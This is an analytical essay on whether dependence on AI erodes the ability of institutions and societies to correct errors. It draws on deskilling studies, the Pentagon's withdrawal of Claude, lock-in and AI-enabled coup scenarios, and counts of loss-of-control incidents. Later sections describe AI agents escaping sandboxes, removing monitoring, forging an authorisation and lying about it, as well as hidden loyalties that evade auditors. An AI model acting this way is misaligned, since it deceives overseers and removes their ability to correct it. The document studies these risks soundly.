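The new checkers may be less independent than their number suggests. In June 2026, a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown on X. X's parent company built that writer on its Grok models and used another customised Grok model to filter out weak drafts. Only AI had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a public note. Some of those posts would otherwise have gone uncorrected, but on others a person may have seen the AI's note and decided not to write their own.

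A simple calculation shows when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose each careful reader of a report has a 1% chance of spotting a particular error, and a model has a 60% chance, as in the test with planted errors. Suppose also that everyone who uses the model gets the same answer and stops reading carefully.

| Readers | Chance that someone finds the error, reading unaided | Chance if all use the same model |
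|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The model greatly improves the chance of catching an error in a report that hardly anyone reads, such as the accounts of a small town. For a famous report, a thousand people using the same model are less likely to catch an error than a thousand people without one. The two methods are equally likely to catch an error at about 91 readers. Using three models that missed different errors would raise the chance to about 94%, and keeping 300 careful readers alongside a single model would raise it to 98%.

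Real checkers fall between these cases. The same model can give different answers to different questions, and many users will keep reading for themselves. But different models can also share mistakes, especially if they learned from the same documents. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. In another study it cites, a small OpenAI model assessed 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or other problems. Repeating the assessments added no scrutiny, whereas one search of a list of retractions would probably have exposed most of the papers.

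X's human raters are a partial safeguard, because a note needs support from people with different political views. But people who disagree politically may still rely on the same sources of information. When users publicly ask Grok whether a post is true, X already counts that as a sign that the post may need a note. If raters also ask Grok whether the resulting note is right, the same model could help choose the post, write the correction and approve it.

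## Whether institutions that depend on AI can still correct it

People who agree that an AI system is faulty still need to be able to manage without it. An institution can lose that ability through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable:

1. It delegates a task to AI because the AI is faster, cheaper or better.
2. Its staff do the task less often and lose some of their skill.
3. The people who review the AI's work can no longer judge it well, so they approve it.
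4. The manual alternative disappears as experienced staff leave and nobody trains replacements.
5. Someone finds a fault, but withdrawing the AI would now cost more than tolerating it.

When a hospital or ministry depends on an AI system, the system's errors are harder to detect if reviewers can't judge its work, and harder to fix if nobody can do that work by hand. Managers may keep the authority to withdraw the system long after they have become unwilling to do so. This is roughly what gradual disempowerment would look like inside a single institution.

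Delegating work to AI is often the right decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of AI in medical diagnosis, including a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the trial, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A clinic that refused such help to keep its staff in practice would probably miss cancers.

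### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that staff lose skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

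The researchers told The Hospitalist that this pointed to a real change in behaviour, especially notable because each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called it the first real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill. But the study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example. The fall was also larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck.

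A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Its rates count colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
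|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not given | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement after the AI was turned off, but this effect almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with low detection rates had done few of the later colonoscopies. The less experienced doctors therefore benefited from AI while they used it but learned little from it.

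The trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and it wouldn't have detected any decline in finding very small polyps. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that suddenly switched off its AI would do worse at first and then recover, so dependence would be harmful but wouldn't disable correction.

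### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Institutions usually rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. In one experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

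An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it.

Training may not be enough to stop AI errors from misleading people. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six cases. Those whose model's advice contained deliberate errors on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

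People over-rely on human advice too. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. But a single AI system may give every doctor in a hospital the same wrong advice.

Sánchez suggests that review works best when checking takes little effort. A doctor can quickly look at a spot that software has marked on a scan, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The suggestion is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. Some faults are also invisible to an individual reviewer, however careful. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool before anyone independent evaluated it, and their doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't easily tell how often it was wrong overall.

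### How the alternative disappears

A doctor who loses a skill may recover it in a few months, but an institution can lose it altogether when its last skilled people retire. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced their staff's abilities. They then hire fewer people, including the beginners who would have become the next experts, and rely more on outside AI companies, which saves money immediately but causes problems later.

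Rohde synthesizes other people's evidence and presents no new data. Salesforce has said that AI reduced some of its need to hire engineers, which fits his account but doesn't show that the company has lost any ability it needs. He also cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had sped them up. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the trial still illustrates how badly people can misjudge how AI affects their work.

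### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that better AI can make human skill collapse. In the model, *H* is human skill and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they need some skill to learn more, although ε lets them learn a little from no skill at all. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a separate equation, delegation grows when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds human skill and when other people are delegating. Better AI therefore leads people to delegate more, which lowers their skill and gives them more reason to delegate.

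Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85. GPT-4 had already passed that threshold in March 2023 by their measure, which compares AI's scores on exams and coding tests with those of human experts.

That threshold is uncertain. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and the collapse comes soon after the AI overtakes them, so the threshold might well be higher for more skilled people. Exam scores are also a poor guide to how much work people will hand over to AI, since a hospital wouldn't let a chatbot take over surgery just because it had passed a medical exam.

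Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They give two recovery times for people with almost no skill left, about 78 time units and about 2,000. The larger figure appears to be a mistake. With the settings they use for it (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and no delegation), skill in their equation rises from zero to 0.5 in only about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing the skill takes about as long, falling from 0.8 to 0.01 in 88 units if people delegate everything and forget at a rate of 0.05.

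In this model, the main obstacle to recovery is that unskilled people have a good reason to keep using the AI, and those who stop may soon start again. An institution that could make itself stop would recover about as fast as it declined, provided it still had somebody to teach the skill.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They say existing evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills fade, one of which comes from the Polish study, but not the sudden collapse or the slow recovery.

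### The delegation-verification dilemma

Institutions may also check AI output less than they would all like. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by accepting whatever seems good enough, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if they both checked AI output when the stakes require it.

For example, suppose two agencies use AI to write reports and rely on each other's. Checking a report takes two hours and prevents an error that would waste five hours, one at the agency that wrote the report and four at the other. The table shows how many hours an agency loses.

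| | Other agency checks | Other agency doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| This agency checks | 2 | 6 |
| This agency doesn't check | 1 | 5 |

Each agency saves an hour by not checking, whatever the other does. But when neither checks, both lose five hours instead of two.

Hila argues that this can lead to lock-in. Careful users can't keep up with rivals who check nothing, so they stop checking too, and switching back is then too hard. The lock-in may break down if undetected errors multiply. Hila also describes two better outcomes. A minority of users might keep checking, or institutions might impose audits, penalties and rules about disclosing a claim's source.

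The dilemma depends on the model's assumed payoffs, which won't hold everywhere. If the agency that made an error bore three of the five wasted hours, each agency would save an hour by checking, and the dilemma would disappear. The dilemma therefore fits shared information, such as research that others cite, better than it fits a hospital that must pay for its own mistakes. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Such claims give hospitals a reason to keep checking.

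Neither model is an observation of irreversible loss. Park and colleagues simulated a collapse, and Hila presents no data.

### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

In 2026 the US military had to remove an AI system it already relied on. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 5 March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

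Removing Claude was difficult because it was the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified military networks, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Palantir's Maven system, which helps identify targets, used Claude, and the military reportedly relied on Claude during strikes on Iran. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, said that it was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". The Pentagon planned to move to OpenAI's systems.

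By 11 September, the US Defense Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It was also introducing leading models tuned for military use. Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The department has since said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that this came eight months after the supply chain risk designation, and that another federal court sided with Anthropic over broader restrictions.

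The withdrawal seems to have run past its deadline, but it worked. This is good evidence that even a deeply embedded model can be replaced. However, the Pentagon switched to other AI systems rather than back to manual work, so the case provides little evidence about whether its staff could manage without AI. The Pentagon also had an unusually large budget and rival companies that wanted its business.

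The withdrawal resulted from a dispute about the terms of use rather than a malfunction, so the military could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. If Claude had begun to misidentify targets, a phase-out lasting months would have been far too slow.

### Keeping an alternative

The defence company Lockheed Martin told KIOS that it expected minimal disruption from the same order because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. An institution that can switch suppliers in a week has much less reason to tolerate a fault. But switching only helps if the new system doesn't have the same fault, and users' attachment to the old system can delay the change, as it did with GPT-4o.

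AI could also preserve skills, depending on its design. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss. The colonoscopy software used in Norway marks possible polyps for the doctor, which may be why novices learned so little from it.

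AI can also help an institution understand its old systems. At Knight Capital, it might have documented the retired function that was still in the order router. Such documentation would make a manual alternative easier to keep, but some knowledge was never written down. Rohde notes that programmers in METR's trial found AI missed important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Better models can infer more from the code, but institutions will still sometimes need to ask the person who built it.

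To keep pilots in practice, the US aviation regulator recommends that they fly by hand when their workload is low. Studies that Park and colleagues cite suggest that pilots should practise judgement as well as handling. Pilots who had long relied on autopilot kept most of their manual skill, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation.

It is unclear how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation with *K* at 0.90, doing a fifth of tasks without AI raised skill from the baseline of 0.16 to only 0.31, although this was a 92% increase. People had to do 40% of tasks themselves to keep just over half of full skill. Few employers would accept that much unaided work for routine jobs, though they might for a small team whose job was to take over in an emergency.

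### When dependence disables correction

Dependence on AI is expensive but reversible if someone can still tell that the AI is failing and the institution can keep essential work going until it has a replacement. Suppose a hospital can manage for two days without its dosing software but needs three months to restore a manual system. If the software has a fault that is tolerable for three months, the hospital can keep using it while restoring the manual system. If the fault is too dangerous to tolerate for that long, the hospital has to choose between harming patients and turning them away. A trained emergency team or a second supplier that could take over within two days would let the hospital correct the fault without making that choice.

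Dependence disables correction when the institution has no such alternative and can't build one in time, or when the only people who could recognise the fault rely on the same AI. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the Pentagon's withdrawal shows an institution in either position.

Costs alone can have a similar effect, even when a replacement is possible. Suppose a fault costs an agency £1 million a year, and withdrawing the AI would cost £3 million now and £1 million more for each year of delay. A director who expects to stay for two years would save money by leaving the fault alone, and the next director would have even more reason to leave it. After ten years the agency would have lost £10 million to avoid spending £3 million, although every director had the authority to fix the fault. The president, not the offices that used Claude, gave the order to drop it, which probably made the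 order easier to carry out.

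## Whether AI lets those in power escape correction

The president could order the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but nobody can give the president such an order. Voters, courts and legislatures can restrain a ruler largely because rulers need other people's cooperation. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd or discard ballots has to find soldiers or officials willing to do it. The head of a company similarly needs staff, who could resign or talk to a journalist, and customers, who could leave.

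Rulers also die, their successors change course, and foreign rivals intervene. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reviews how these events have ended regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime just by being better places to live. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is partly why Soviet party members lost faith in communism. He considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so something other than ageing must usually remove dictators first.

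Leaders often lose power because their own supporters, such as soldiers or security forces, launch a coup or stand by while somebody else does. AI could do these supporters' jobs without having their reasons to refuse.

### Goals, staff and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution run by AGI could spend millions of years, and plausibly trillions, pursuing almost any goal its founders chose.

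To keep pursuing its founders' goal, an institution would have to remember that goal accurately. Founders who write down their wishes leave a lot out, and nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, either an AI that had learned the founders' goal in detail or a digital copy of a founder's brain. Whenever a new kind of dispute came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

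Digital storage can also be extremely reliable. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would spread them around the world to keep a single fire from destroying them all.

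Preserving an institution's goal doesn't help if its staff don't pursue it, and human staff also want other things, such as status and survival. Finnveden and colleagues think AI staff could be more faithful if people solve alignment, and that a dominant institution would need only a fairly easy solution. Its AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, and could be slow and expensive because the institution could ban anything faster. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders', since the alternative is to trust many generations of human successors.

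AI staff might still drift as they learned about the world. The institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote of many copies. It could also keep them away from any idea that kept changing their minds, and in the extreme case it could stop all progress in philosophy. The scheme conflicts most directly with correction here, because a check that catches corrupted staff would also catch staff who had realised that the founders were wrong.

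The institution would also have to survive disasters and rebellions. An asteroid or supervolcano threatens the whole world mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and AI doesn't depend on crops. If the institution had uncontested military and economic power, it could guard against rebellion by assigning an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. But at the slowest price decline they cite, sixfold per decade, the cost would fall to about a fifth of that output after 20 years. They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction,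 forming a rival power or escaping into space.

### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues say their claims are mostly about feasibility, not likelihood. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure about faithful staff because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They also assume that the institution already dominates the world, or that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create it. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build something they couldn't later change.

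Finnveden and colleagues expect that failing to solve alignment would leave misaligned AI in charge rather than return us to ordinary human politics. This seems to skip a middle case in which AI remains useful but is too erratic to command an army, so a ruler still needs people for the most important jobs.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says it is "reasonably likely", though he isn't confident, that events within our lifetimes will have effects that could easily have gone another way but last for much of civilisation's future. An AI boom could give one country or alliance a decisive lead, and much longer lives would give its leaders more to gain from keeping power. They might also be able to choose the values of the next generation, most of which he expects to be AI. A dictator who could do this wouldn't need surveillance, because no one would want to rebel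 or think that anything was wrong. Society would then have lost the ability to detect its mistakes as well as the authority to correct them.

MacAskill also suggests that rulers could make their power permanent in stages, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep making each stage safer than the one before. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each stage, the chance that the government never fell would be about 81%. MacAskill describes several ways AI could reduce the risk, but nobody knows whether the risk would shrink that fast.

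But ten of these stages would last more than 10,000 years, and a failure doesn't have to last nearly that long to disable correction. If nobody can remove a regime for 60 years, most of its subjects will spend their adult lives unable to correct it.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power.

If AI replaces soldiers, police and officials, a leader could escape correction by having it built to obey him personally. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an interview about the paper, Davidson starts with how people stage coups without AI. An ordinary plotter has to recruit other people, any of whom could refuse or report the plot. A plotter with a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer recruits.

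Another way is through hidden loyalties. An AI system might appear to serve the army or the government while secretly serving whoever had tampered with its training. Auditors would have to detect this, and they aren't yet very good at it. Anthropic's auditing agents had access to the training data when they looked for a hidden goal, but a defence ministry that bought a finished system might not.

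The third danger is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might control AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, hack or design weapons, and their opponents would have nothing comparable for defence. This could happen without secret training, since it requires only a decision about who may use the system and for what.

A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. That might deter a cautious plotter, but if the plotter went ahead, everyone else would end up with either a dictator or an AI that nobody controlled.

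### Police AI and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps rulers resist pressure comes from facial recognition, an older technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use by Chinese police. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial-recognition AI, and matched the purchases with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China's prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

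When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), police contracts to buy AI rose by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the next quarter, depending on the method.

It was harder to tell whether the AI worked. Police buy the most AI where they have had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They used an algorithm to pick out the conditions that best predicted unrest, such as thunder in one prefecture on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

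A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather on incidents by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents brought six. The reduction was about half or more where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone didn't reduce the effect.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This suggests that the result came from the police's use of AI, and not just from having a modern or competent local government. But police didn't buy AI at random, and other differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. The main estimate is also imprecise, and was significant only at the 10% level in two of its four versions. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

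Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. This is a small sign that a government with AI may need fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed unrest, an AI company had produced about 49% more software, and it became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's spending to control protest therefore helped fund better AI, which could make protest easier to control.

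When people can't vote a government out, protests are one way to tell it that something is wrong. Cutting an increase in unrest by a quarter weakens that signal but doesn't remove it. The data also end in 2020, before language models could easily read and summarise what people write to one another. Newer accounts cover more of what AI might do, but they rely more on argument. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI could isolate, distract and impoverish citizens as well as watch them and automate violence against them. That is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how much any regime has gained.

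### What autocrats can't see

AI might also make autocrats worse at ruling. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that it could reinforce a regime's own ideology and give it a false impression of consensus. Censorship and fear keep honest opinions out of the data, so a system trained on it shows more agreement than there is. The ruler then becomes more confident in failing policies. The people at the top probably can't see the bias, which makes it very hard to correct.

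This argument is stronger for knowing what people think than for knowing where they are. Facial recognition works as well on citizens who hide their opinions as on those who don't, which may be why it was useful to Chinese police despite censorship. A regime can also deliberately leave some sources of information open. Beraja and colleagues note that the Chinese authorities haven't generally censored reports of local unrest, and that these reports may help the central government find out what is happening in the provinces.

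Even if Farrell and colleagues are right, their argument is only partly reassuring. A deluded ruler may fall sooner, but until then he will make more mistakes, and his subjects will have no good way to correct them.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes a different problem, that of setting the threshold for a system that predicts who is a threat. If the regime sets the threshold low, police punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, but if it is high, real opponents escape notice. The article gives China as an example of a state that alternates between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

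An invented example shows how bad the choice can be. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million are organising against the government. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 harmless people. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 10,000 but miss half the organisers.

But better AI would make this choice less painful, and a ruler who no longer needed the public's cooperation could ignore the backlash. So the problem is serious for a state that still depends on its people's work and taxes, but much less serious for the self-sufficient institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine.

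### Rivals and auditors

A ruler's rivals will usually have AI too. Openly available models are thought to be only months behind the best closed ones, so a small group would currently struggle to keep a large lead for long. But MacAskill argues that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive.

Foreign rivals also protect a country's independence better than they protect its people's rights. MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. A dictator in one of them would no longer have to fear invasion, which has ended many earlier regimes. Rivals inside the country, such as opposition parties and independent agencies with their own AI, would do more to keep him correctable.

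AI can help such groups audit the powerful, and *AI-tocracy* is itself an example. Beraja and colleagues trained a model on 13,000 hand-labelled software products to sort the rest by customer and function. Their record of unrest came from a database that uses machine learning to classify news reports. These tools let a small team study police purchases across a country of more than a billion people. A newspaper or court could examine a government's spending in much the same way.

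But the team could do this only because the Chinese government had published its contracts, and a government that disliked the results could stop publishing them. Somebody also has to be willing and able to act on what an audit finds. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that Americans keep their institutions accountable by questioning and contesting authority, and that AI that thinks for people challenges this. An opposition that can't win an election or a court case also gains little from a more accurate list of the government's crimes.

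### Locking in the means of correction

Lock-in could also protect good institutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. This is close to Popper's view that no majority should be entitled to abandon the rule of law. Rulers who want to cancel an election now have to fear that their staff will refuse to help. An AI workforce could also refuse, and it might be harder to bribe or frighten than human staff.

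MacAskill describes how AGI could enforce a constitution. The enforcers would keep copies of the original AGI and restart one from time to time to check that they themselves hadn't drifted. He compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, so that Americans could ask them what the Constitution meant.

But the founders' constitution protected slavery, and later judges read some of its words in ways the founders probably wouldn't have accepted. If Americans had been required to consult the founders' ghosts, they couldn't have corrected the law through such readings and would have needed a formal amendment every time.

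The AI enforcer might also misinterpret the constitution. People can correct its mistake only if they can change the enforcer, but then a usurper could try to change it too. Ordinary constitutions have the same problem with their amendment rules, and drafters usually deal with it by making changes slow and requiring several bodies to agree. That approach seems sensible here too. An enforcer that protected only elections, a free press and people's ability to amend the enforcer itself would leave almost every other decision open. This would be far safer than locking in a complete set of values, although it would still require AI that follows rules reliably.

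### How much depends on AI that doesn't exist yet

The case for permanent lock-in depends almost entirely on future technology. It requires AGI, dependable alignment and usually a single dominant power. MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, but that isn't evidence that anyone could make AGI loyal for a thousand years. In 2026, some AI agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and others removed monitoring without permission, so a dictator who gave such agents control of his secret police would be taking a considerable risk.

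A coup would require much less of AI. The plotters' AI would have to replace or outmanoeuvre the people who could stop them by refusing to cooperate, perhaps for only a few days, and it wouldn't have to stay loyal through centuries of learning. No one has shown that AI can do this either. But researchers can already train models with hidden aims that auditors often miss, and Chinese police seem to have got some help from much simpler AI.

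A coup could also make later lock-in easier. Plotters who seized power before AGI existed could keep power by ordinary means, such as censorship and arrests, and decide what the first AGI would be loyal to.

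## What evidence would settle the question

Incident counts can easily mislead about whether AI shifts failures toward those that disable correction. They usually omit failures that disable detection, because nobody noticed them. They also rise when detection improves, even if nothing else has changed.

Suppose 200 failures happen every year, and 10 of them (5%) are disabling, meaning they damage the records or alarms that would reveal them. In the first year, monitors catch half of the ordinary failures and one in ten of the disabling ones, so the published figures include 96 failures, about 1% of them disabling. In the second year, better monitors catch 90% of the ordinary failures and half of the disabling ones, so the figures include 176 failures, nearly 3% of them disabling. A newspaper could accurately report that recorded failures had almost doubled and that the disabling share of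 them had almost tripled, even though the actual number of failures of each kind had stayed the same.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

One widely reported count of AI loss-of-control incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with AISI funding. By late August 2026, it had recorded 1,664 cases that year, including 158 in June and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

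*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype was used to look for scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

1. A program collects posts on X that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or surprise, and include an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model throws out the posts that are clearly irrelevant.
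3. A stronger model reads the rest and scores the evidence from 0 to 9.
4. The researchers keep reports that score at least 5, drop experiments and merge duplicates.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, this process reduced about 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. Roughly three quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score, and none scored 9. On a test set of 52 posts, the scoring model matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers matched each other.

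Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't explain the whole increase. But several new coding agents came out in those months, and if people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the risk per task. The Observatory has no figure for the number of tasks, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish a greater tendency to scheme from greater use or changes in reporting. The jump in July is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion that month and the news probably made users more likely to post about odd behaviour.

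The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number reported. Eastern Eye notes that someone has to notice an incident, recognise its significance and post about it, and that most of this year's cases came from software developers. Disabling failures are undercounted the most, because a developer will notice that an agent has deleted his files but may never notice that it has edited a log.

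A few of the recorded cases affected the means of correction. One agent published malicious packages to a public software registry, and its user couldn't remove them because of login problems the agent had created. Another forged a message authorising it to deploy a website, then claimed that the user had written it. Most of the harm in the collection was limited or easy to undo, often because there were backups. That is mildly encouraging, but the collection leaves out failures whose evidence was lost, because the people affected couldn't have posted it.

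### Other counts and duties to report

The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. It added 148 incidents between May and July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), fewer than half as many as the Observatory found in July alone. The OECD monitor lists about 16,358 incidents and hazards, including an open letter from economists about job losses. Another entry is for press coverage of the Observatory's July figures (*Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026). These counts measure different things, and one sometimes includes coverage of another, so adding them up would be meaningless.

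Warning scales have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels, and the lowest means that nobody has observed any indicators of loss of control. That could be because systems are safe or because they are unsafe and the monitors are broken. In August, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that support the same conclusion.

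Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of the gaps, because companies see a lot that users don't. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 2027. But these deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so a failure that nobody notices doesn't trigger them.

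California's law comes closest to describing correction-disabling failures. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition would probably exclude a coding agent that removed a monitor through a misunderstanding, even if the monitor stayed off for a year.

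The Observatory's experts want governments to make AI companies monitor systematically for loss of control and publish what they find, according to Профиль. This seems more useful than a shorter deadline, because a company would have to look for failures even if it had not noticed any.

### What each failure damaged

A better record of serious incidents would show whether each failure itself damaged records, alarms, backups, or anyone's authority to stop it. Existing classifications mostly cover other things. MIT's incident tracker, for example, sorts cases by cause, domain, legal risk level and severity of harm. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest the more relevant test of whether errors remain "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable".

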